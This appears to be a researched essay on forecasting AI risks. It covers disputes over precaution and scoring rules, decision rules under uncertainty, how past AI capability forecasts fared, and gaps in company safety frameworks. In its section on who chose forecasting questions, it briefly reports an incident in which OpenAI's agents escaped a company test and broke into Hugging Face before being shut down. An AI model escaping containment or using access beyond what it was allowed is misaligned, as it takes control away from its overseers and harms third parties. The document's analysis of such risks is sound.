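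Tetlock and colleagues also think precaution relies on hidden probabilities. Taleb's group accepts that some risk claims are frivolous and would limit special precautions to systemic, multiplicative dangers. Tetlock and colleagues say this still leaves open how improbable a disaster story must be before a regulator may ignore it. Without such a threshold, they argue, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or a particle collider.

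In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) reject the attempt to reconcile the two approaches and deny that the 2013 paper called them complementary. They show that a modest error in a probability can correspond to a much larger error in the size of the loss. If the tail exponent α is 0.5, a tenfold error in the probability corresponds to a hundredfold error in the loss. They also ask what practical difference it would make to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%.

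Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in the fall of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. A change that large should affect how much a government spends on preparing.

Taleb has the stronger case on the mathematics, since a good record on yes-or-no questions is little evidence of skill at judging the size of losses. Forecasters could partly address this by estimating the chances of losses above $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, which would begin to describe the tail. Tetlock is more convincing on priorities, because no government can afford to prepare fully for everything. An official who funds vaccine stockpiles ahead of asteroid defence has made a judgment about likelihood, even without writing down a number.

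### Why tournaments barely reward accuracy on rare events

Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods may help less and less as events become rarer. Scoring is part of the problem. If the true chance of an event is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected cost in Brier score is

(*q* − *p*)²

The same tenfold error, saying 0.1% when the true chance is 1%, therefore adds only 0.000081 to the expected penalty, less than the 0.0001 added by saying 51% for a fair coin. A forecaster who wants to win has reason to spend time on questions with odds near even and very little on rare dangers.

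*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but does no better than chance on the more common ones, for an average score of about 0.125, where lower is better. Another has no insight into the rare events but some skill on the more common ones, and gets a better score of about 0.1.

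The Brier score can favor a forecast that calls a real danger impossible over one that slightly overestimates it. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of zero raises the expected penalty by 0.0001 compared with a forecast of 1%, while a forecast of 3% raises it by 0.0004. *The problem with the Brier score* objects that a forecast of zero is a disaster when the event sometimes happens, while a low but inexact probability is a fairly good attempt.

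Luck makes it even harder to tell which forecasters are accurate. If a tournament asked 300 independent questions, far more than most do, and each event had a true chance of 1%, there would be a 5% chance that no events happened and about a 20% chance that at most one did. With no more than one event, a forecaster who always said 0.1% would get a better Brier score than one who correctly said 1%, despite being wrong by a factor of ten.

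In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock conclude that conventional tournaments are "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because the stakes are extreme, feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. They recommend switching to a logarithmic score, which would penalize the tenfold understatement about 70 times as heavily as the coin error. This gives forecasters a much better reason to think carefully about small probabilities, but so few of the events occur that the wrong forecaster would still win the 300-question tournament about 20% of the time.

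Karger and colleagues' main proposal is reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of accurate forecasters each predict the other team's median answer. Teams can then get a score within days, even on a question about 2050. The rules are designed so that forecasters score best by giving their honest best guess. But if both teams have the same blind spot, they could predict each other perfectly and both be wrong about the world. Karger and colleagues call such measures imperfect proxies and want to check them against real outcomes where possible. They also propose special techniques for eliciting very small probabilities.

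Some researchers would penalise forecasters more for underestimating a catastrophe than for overestimating it. Karger and colleagues oppose this because it would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. In their view, if policymakers ignore anything below 1%, researchers should explain why a smaller risk to a billion people matters, without changing the forecast. That seems right, because decision-makers can add their own caution to an honest estimate but cannot easily correct for an unknown amount of exaggeration.

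### When the argument itself may be wrong

Sometimes an assessor has no track record to rely on but does have a calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose an AI company argues that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that the argument has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it does. The possible flaw then adds a risk of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the company's figure. It accounts for almost all of the total risk, so lowering the company's figure further would make almost no difference. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific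 Research* (2017), a physicist once put the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^−40. A number that small is almost no guide to the real risk, which depends on whether the physics is right.

A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues use 0.1% in their example, but they cite a model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

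Safety arguments can also have flaws that experts miss. An American particle collider ran for five years based on a safety report that relied partly on the Earth's long survival. Two researchers then noticed that this evidence was weaker than it seemed, since nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still reassuringly low.

The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three. Physicists first argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. Second, if black holes did not evaporate, cosmic rays should already have been making similar ones without harming the Earth. The collider's could be more dangerous only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge, which seemed unlikely. Third, if that argument also failed, any black holes able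 to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. An AI company could similarly combine tests showing that a model lacks a dangerous skill with safeguards that would work even if it had the skill. This helps only if no single mistake could undermine both the tests and the safeguards.

The formula raises estimates only when they are extremely low, because almost any alternative is then higher, and it lowers extremely high ones. A critic would therefore be wrong to object that it makes everything look dangerous. It also barely changes a figure like the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI, which comes from personal judgment and presumably already allows for some doubt. A more serious problem is that nobody knows the risk if the argument fails. Assuming that risk is one in ten instead of one in a thousand would raise the company's total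 from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The formula is good at showing that a tiny probability is unreliable, but it does not provide a reliable replacement.

### Choosing without a single probability

Decision theorists have developed rules for choosing when nobody trusts the probabilities. Suppose a company has to decide what to do with a powerful new model. The invented figures below give the net benefit to society in billions of dollars. A choice's regret in a scenario is how far its net benefit falls below that of the best choice. The last two columns give each choice's largest regret.

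| Choice | Model proves safe | Criminals misuse it | It causes a catastrophe | Largest regret, first two scenarios | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 | −20 | −1,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Release to vetted users | 7 | −2 | −100 | 3 | 100 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Under **minimax regret**, the company makes the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for that scenario. If the company considers only the first two scenarios, it would release the model to vetted users, which is never more than $3 billion worse than the best choice. Under a related rule, maximin, it would make the choice whose worst outcome is least bad, which is to withhold the model. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the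 two rules, although they agree only in special cases.

**Robust decision making** means finding a choice that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, then identifying the conditions under which it would fail. With the first two scenarios, vetted release has the highest expected benefit whenever the chance of misuse is between about 14% and 78%, so the company can choose it without agreeing on a precise figure. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend a similar approach for governments. They suggest that governments treat forecasts of human-level AI as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners do, and start with measures that help in all of them, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test models.

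**Precaution against catastrophe** rules out any choice that could plausibly lead to ruin, so here the company would withhold the model. For systemic dangers, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo would demand "evidence of no harm" before going ahead. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a milder version, in which larger possible disasters require less evidence to justify action. The standard objection, Pascal's mugging, is that a sufficiently terrible story would then justify banning almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be true, but the reply relies on probabilities, much as Tetlock would expect.

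Ignoring probability altogether can lead to excessive caution. Once the table includes the catastrophe, minimax regret also favours withholding the model, even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. But if the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and the model proving safe, vetted release has a higher expected benefit than withholding when the chance of catastrophe is below about 6.5%. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about policy, arguing that almost any safety spending looks justified if one mentions a catastrophe, while the innovations that excessive caution prevents are hard to count.

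### Who chooses the scenarios

All three rules avoid probabilities, but their choices depend on which scenarios someone lists. Adding the catastrophe changed the minimax regret choice from vetted release to withholding, and adding another scenario can change it back. Suppose someone else's AI launches a devastating attack that the company's model could have helped to stop. If society would lose $500 billion with the model withheld, $60 billion with vetted release and $50 billion with full release, the largest regret from withholding rises to $450 billion. The largest regret from vetted release is $100 billion, so it is the best choice again.

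*Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them, from radical uncertainty, in which they cannot even think of all the relevant events. Minimax regret helps with Knightian uncertainty but not with radical uncertainty.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, acknowledge that decision theory does not explain how to decide which scenarios are possible. Manski and others had applied minimax regret to climate policy using six prominent climate models, and Dominitz and Manski concede that all six may be wrong. They propose giving each scenario a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs in the set of possible scenarios, and multiplying its regret by that weight. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not add up to 1.

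If the first two scenarios in the table have a weight of 1, the company should withhold the model when the catastrophe's weight is above 0.1 and release it to vetted users when the weight is lower. The decision again depends on one uncertain number. Dominitz and Manski say that the weight is not a probability, but people who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe would probably disagree about its weight for the same reasons.

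Their other suggestion, which is more useful against omission, is to add a "none of the above" scenario and ask the decision-maker to set limits on how much better or worse each choice could turn out in it. If most surprises are likely to be unpleasant, this favours the safer choice. It also includes unlisted dangers in the calculation, which the shortened fault trees in the psychology experiments did not. The decision-maker still has to judge how bad those dangers could be, and a company eager to release its model has a reason to set that limit low.

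## What the forecasting record shows

If AI developments get too little weight, past forecasts about them should mostly have been too low. Since 2022, researchers have collected dated probability forecasts from superforecasters, biologists and AI specialists, and they can now compare many of these with what happened. Forecasts of test scores and company revenue were too low more often than too high, but forecasts of how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory were too high. Very few of the forecasts with known outcomes concerned rare harms.

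### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. It was in this tournament that the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The organisers put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of them concerned AI test results that surprised both groups:

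| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

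The four results were not independent, because the same general improvements in language models raised all four scores. Anyone who learned that models had become unexpectedly good at competition mathematics should also have raised their estimate of the chance of an Olympiad gold. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities, which gives about 3 in 100,000, therefore makes their forecasts look worse than they were.

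The superforecasters' estimates imply at most a 2.3% chance of all four results, because the combined chance cannot be higher than that of the least likely one, an Olympiad gold. It could be close to 2.3% if an Olympiad gold almost always came with high scores on the other tests. That upper limit is more than 700 times the product of the four probabilities. Four correlated misses may amount to little more than one fairly large surprise. The upper limit for the experts is 8.6%, so the evidence against them is weaker.

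The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 32, and the experts by a factor of 60.

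Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their views on long-term dangers and found correlations close to zero. Neither superforecasters' underestimate of the Olympiad result nor their good record on short-term questions is therefore evidence of whether their 0.38% estimate for extinction is too low. But the comparison used only 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons, so it could have missed a modest link. More answers are due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick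 Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Two biology forecasts that missed in opposite directions

Forecasts about AI's skills in biology bear more directly on danger, because some of those skills could help somebody make a weapon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked them when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025.

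The experts also gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. These figures are consistent only if the chance of AI matching the top team is at most 20%, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3%. Since AI had matched the top team, the experts' estimates implied a risk about five times their baseline.

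This is the best example in the record of a missed capability leading forecasters to underweight a harm. But a group's medians may not describe any one member, and nobody has tested the 1.5% figure. The experts also thought the danger was manageable. In a related scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they estimated that safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

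A second study measured uplift, which is how much access to an AI model improves what a person can do compared with other tools. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

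Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted these completion rates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their median predictions. The last column below divides the rate with AI by the rate without it.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
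| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

If the overall forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people with AI would have finished instead of four. Forecasters were also too optimistic about the group without AI, so some of the error came from underestimating how hard the work is for beginners.

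The forecasters probably overestimated uplift as well, but the trial was too small to be sure. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' ratio of 2.3. The virologists estimated the completion rates worst, yet their ratio was the closest to 1.4. People with AI also tended to get further, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

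The results of the virology test and the laboratory trial are compatible, because the test measures how well a model answers questions and the trial measures what a beginner can do in the lab with a model's help. In the trial, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. On computer-based biology tasks, which require no lab work, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

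After seeing the trial results, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Those forecasts may prove too low if the forecasters treated the 2025 result as a lasting limit on AI rather than a measurement of that summer's models.

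### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

The AI 2025 survey offers a test of whether people who follow AI closely underestimate it. The website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, asked people to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

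Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasters' median predictions with the results. The medians were almost exactly right on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, and on FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. They were too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% predicted, 82% actual), and on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use (60% predicted, 72.6% actual). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems (88% predicted, 80.9% actual). OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%, so some forecasters could take that result into account.

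Even these forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was partly out of date, which may have lowered their forecasts slightly. But Epoch AI calculates that, even from a better starting figure of $6.4 billion, the growth that many respondents expected would have produced at most $19.2 billion.

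By contrast, forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The survey asked about danger by having respondents forecast the risk levels that OpenAI would assign to its own models. They put the chance of a higher level at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts imply about a 12% chance of all three increases even if they were independent, so the result is not evidence of poor calibration. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much models would help non-experts with biological weapons. That may be right, but OpenAI's rating is a judgment about its models rather than a measurement of harm, and Hong and colleagues could not show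 that the models of mid-2025 helped more beginners finish.

Revenue was less of a surprise to people who expected the fastest progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* says that the AI 2027 scenario predicted $18 billion in revenue for OpenAI, close to the actual figure of about $20 billion. But in the AI 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected it later.

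### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, came third in the AI 2025 survey. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimating revenue, with a prediction of about $17 billion. These errors are the opposite of the usual complaint that people underestimate test scores and exaggerate AI's usefulness.

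On January 14, 2026, Cotra published a longer list of forecasts for the end of that year. One used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model should complete half the time. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for December was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this was much too low. A new model had already reached about 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra now guessed that the best models would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

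With less than a month to go, the list compares with events as follows:

| Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| Time horizon of 24 hours | Probably too low, but hard to verify |
| Score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | Close; GPT-6 Astra scored 166, and newer models have since taken the lead |
| Annualised revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Probably too low |
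| 80% chance that AI can solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Happened |
| About a 20% chance that AI can write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal | Happened, on most readings |
| 10% chance that AI can do nearly all AI research | No public sign of it |
| 0.5% chance that people permanently lose control of some AI systems | Has not happened |

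The time horizon is hard to check because the models' abilities exceeded what the test could measure. In May, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR released an update with much longer tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

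The index score comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Wiblin calculated in July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion in revenue. Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Even so, the three companies together have probably passed Cotra's $110 billion.

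The mathematical forecasts were the furthest off. In July, systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks at the Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures, as OpenAI explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In early November, an AI system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing theory. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, described the result in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

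Cotra had asked whether AI could write a publishable paper "from scratch". A strict judge might object that people had posed both conjectures long before, but either proof would be worth publishing in a top journal. This result alone does not show that Cotra was badly calibrated, but AI far exceeded the standard of a respectable paper by solving a problem that had been unsolved since 1991. Cotra gave the more modest result a 20% chance, and presumably gave the actual ones much less.

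### An expert panel that events overtook

Cotra revised the time-horizon forecast within weeks. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group of forecasters about a stricter measure, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The questions were part of the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The record was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two.

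The panel expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, which means doubling about every seven months. According to Wiblin, the horizon grew at roughly that pace until the middle of 2024 and has since doubled about every four months. At the faster pace, the panel should have expected more than six hours by December. Many experts therefore seem to have relied on the older trend or expected the recent one to slow.

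Their longer forecasts may be too cautious for the same reason. The median expert gave models an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Starting from the May result, models would reach eight hours in under six months with a doubling every four months, or in about ten months with a doubling every seven.

There were reasons to be cautious about extrapolating from AI time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people half an hour were barely harder for AI than those taking two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who expected each doubling to come as easily as the early ones could have overestimated progress. The measure is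 also less certain for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks used in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

### From test scores to useful work

Progress on tests does not translate directly into progress on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, or roughly even odds. By May, the best model on METR's tests had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours or more, at least four times as long. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that forecasters who treat METR's figure as a measure of ordinary work will expect too much.

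Naam argues from similar company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between forecasts and real work is large and growing. Other evidence from November supports the claim that it is large. Kelly Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

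Some well-informed people, however, underestimated the overall pace of research. METR investigated AI's effect on work at Anthropic and concluded in November that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of AI. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

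Outsiders cannot check this properly. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Greenblatt's upper figure is also at the bottom of METR's range, so the error may be smaller than it looks.

AI revenue is another measure of usefulness, since customers are unlikely to spend tens of billions of dollars on something they cannot use. It may have grown faster than forecasters expected because AI was worth paying for even when it could not replace an employee. A programmer who saves two hours a day will buy a subscription even if the model fails half its longer tasks.

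### Errors by type of question

| Type of question | Forecast too low | About right | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | All four AI tests in the 2022 tournament; the virology test; Cybench and OSWorld; very probably the expert panel's time horizon | RE-Bench and FrontierMath in the AI 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified; most of Cotra's 2025 forecasts |
| Revenue | The AI 2025 survey; Cotra for 2025 and probably 2026 | *AI 2027* on OpenAI | None |
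| Practical effect | The speed-up at Anthropic, on METR's evidence | None | Beginners' success in the laboratory; METR's horizons applied to real research |
| Harm | None scored; OpenAI's biological risk level is only a proxy | None scored | None scored |

Benchmark forecasts erred mainly on the low side, but the size of the error depended on the forecaster. Superforecasters and biologists expected progress to take years longer than it did, while the AI enthusiasts in the 2025 survey did not consistently guess too high or too low. Since not all forecasters underestimate AI progress, a company could probably reduce the error by choosing different ones. Even most of the enthusiasts underestimated revenue, however. Forecasts of practical effects erred in both directions, and the overestimates came mostly from people who expected good test results to carry over to work in a laboratory or office.

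The record contains perhaps three or four independent surprises, fewer than the number of low forecasts suggests. The forecasts for MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad and the virology test all underestimated the same rapid improvement in language models, and the low revenue forecasts for 2025 reflect one error that many people shared.

Questions that ask for a date can also make forecasters look too cautious when the results are checked early. Suppose forecasters expect ten developments around 2030, and half arrive early and half late. Someone who checks in 2026 will find only early arrivals, because the other questions are still open, and will conclude that the forecasts were too late. The Olympiad and virology results may partly reflect this bias. Questions with a fixed deadline, such as those about the 2025 benchmarks, do not have it, and forecasts on those questions were closer to the outcomes.

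After these corrections, forecasters still show a moderate tendency to expect powerful models later than they arrive. There is weaker evidence that they also overestimate what an ordinary person can do with one. An assessor who plans to add precautions when AI passes a virology test should have them ready earlier than experts advise. But the test result alone would be poor evidence that thousands of beginners could now make a virus.

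### Who chose the questions

People who expect very rapid AI progress wrote the questions for the AI 2025 survey, which Epoch AI describes as a way to track something like the *AI 2027* worldview. Five of its 11 questions were about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's risk levels, one about revenue and one about public opinion. None asked whether AI would injure anyone or cause a costly accident. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the organisers say they focus on the developments they consider most important to track. Someone more worried about discrimination or fraud would have written different questions and might have found a different pattern of errors.

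The Forecasting Research Institute has asked directly about rare harms, including large epidemics and nuclear attacks. The answer to its question about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 will probably be uninformative, because a year without an outbreak is very likely whether the risk is 0.2% or 2%.

Lesser AI incidents happen often enough for forecasts of them to be scored, but neither the AI 2025 survey nor Cotra's list for 2026 included them. Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that people would lose control of AI systems so completely that even the US military could not regain it. Six months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a company test, broke into Hugging Face and were then shut down, and nothing on the list covered an incident of that kind. By the definitions used earlier, this was omission by the people who chose the questions, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who answered every question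 would have given no warning of the break-in.

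## What company frameworks and laws tell assessors to look for

Safety frameworks and laws largely determine which dangers AI companies test for, much as the writer of a forecasting survey decides which dangers get a forecast. Staff have limited time and mostly test models for the dangers on an official list, so a company can follow its own policy and obey the law yet still neglect a danger that appears in neither. Comparing these lists with one another and with later events is a fairly direct way to look for omissions.

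### Twelve company frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI scored 33% and Cohere came last with 8%. A company could score 54% by adopting the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

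Most of the companies monitor two to four kinds of danger, chosen from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One SaferAI criterion covers the search for risks that nobody has identified yet. To score well, a policy must commit the company to a dedicated search before a model's release and describe the searchers' time, resources, expertise and access to the model. A search by the company's own staff counts for 70% of the score and one by outsiders for 30%. The scorers give nothing if the policy doesn't mention such a search, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial account, and up to 100% for fuller ones.

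Nine of the 12 companies scored zero. Amazon scored 10%, and G42 and NVIDIA scored 7% each. NVIDIA's policy says it may test for "emerging risks", which earned 10% for internal searches and nothing for external ones. Internal searches make up 70% of the score, so NVIDIA's total was 7%.

In an early version of its framework, OpenAI committed to a permanent effort to find and add new categories of risk, and conceded that the existing categories were almost certainly incomplete. The current version has no such commitment, even though the company had already considered the problem.

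The zeros somewhat overstate the problem. SaferAI scores the search for new risks after release separately, and Meta gets 63% for that. Unknown risks also count for only a fifth of the risk identification score, which is a quarter of the total. A perfect search would therefore add just five percentage points to a company's overall score, and the low median mostly reflects other weaknesses.

Scores also depend on the scorers' judgment. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies, published scores for five companies on the same question, giving OpenAI 3% and the other four zero. OpenAI had not revised its framework between the two exercises, so the drop from 3% to zero came from the scoring. That difference hardly matters, but scorers can disagree much more about companies' overall ratings. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard,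 AI Lab Watch, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, which is the largest risk a company is willing to accept. SaferAI gives the example of less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage a year. The companies use undefined words such as "severe" and "acceptable", and none states its tolerance as a probability combined with a size of loss. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a company has underestimated a danger or has estimated it correctly and accepted it.

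Some companies have made their thresholds vaguer. Google DeepMind's framework used to define dangerous automation of AI research as a substantial acceleration, for example to twice the rate of progress in 2020–2024. The next version dropped the example and refers only to a substantial acceleration over historical rates. A doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic would have matched the old example, but Google DeepMind's managers could argue about whether it fits the new wording. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded those for cybersecurity. The final version, published the month after Grok 4 came out, left them out.

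SaferAI warns that documents may not reflect practice. For example, Anthropic described open-ended searches for harmful behaviour in 2022, but its framework does not mention them, and the researchers could not tell whether they had continued. xAI promised to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a safety report. The scores for unknown risks probably understate what companies do, since curious researchers will investigate strange behaviour even if no policy requires it. But because this work is voluntary, they can easily drop it when a deadline approaches.

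### How the lists have changed

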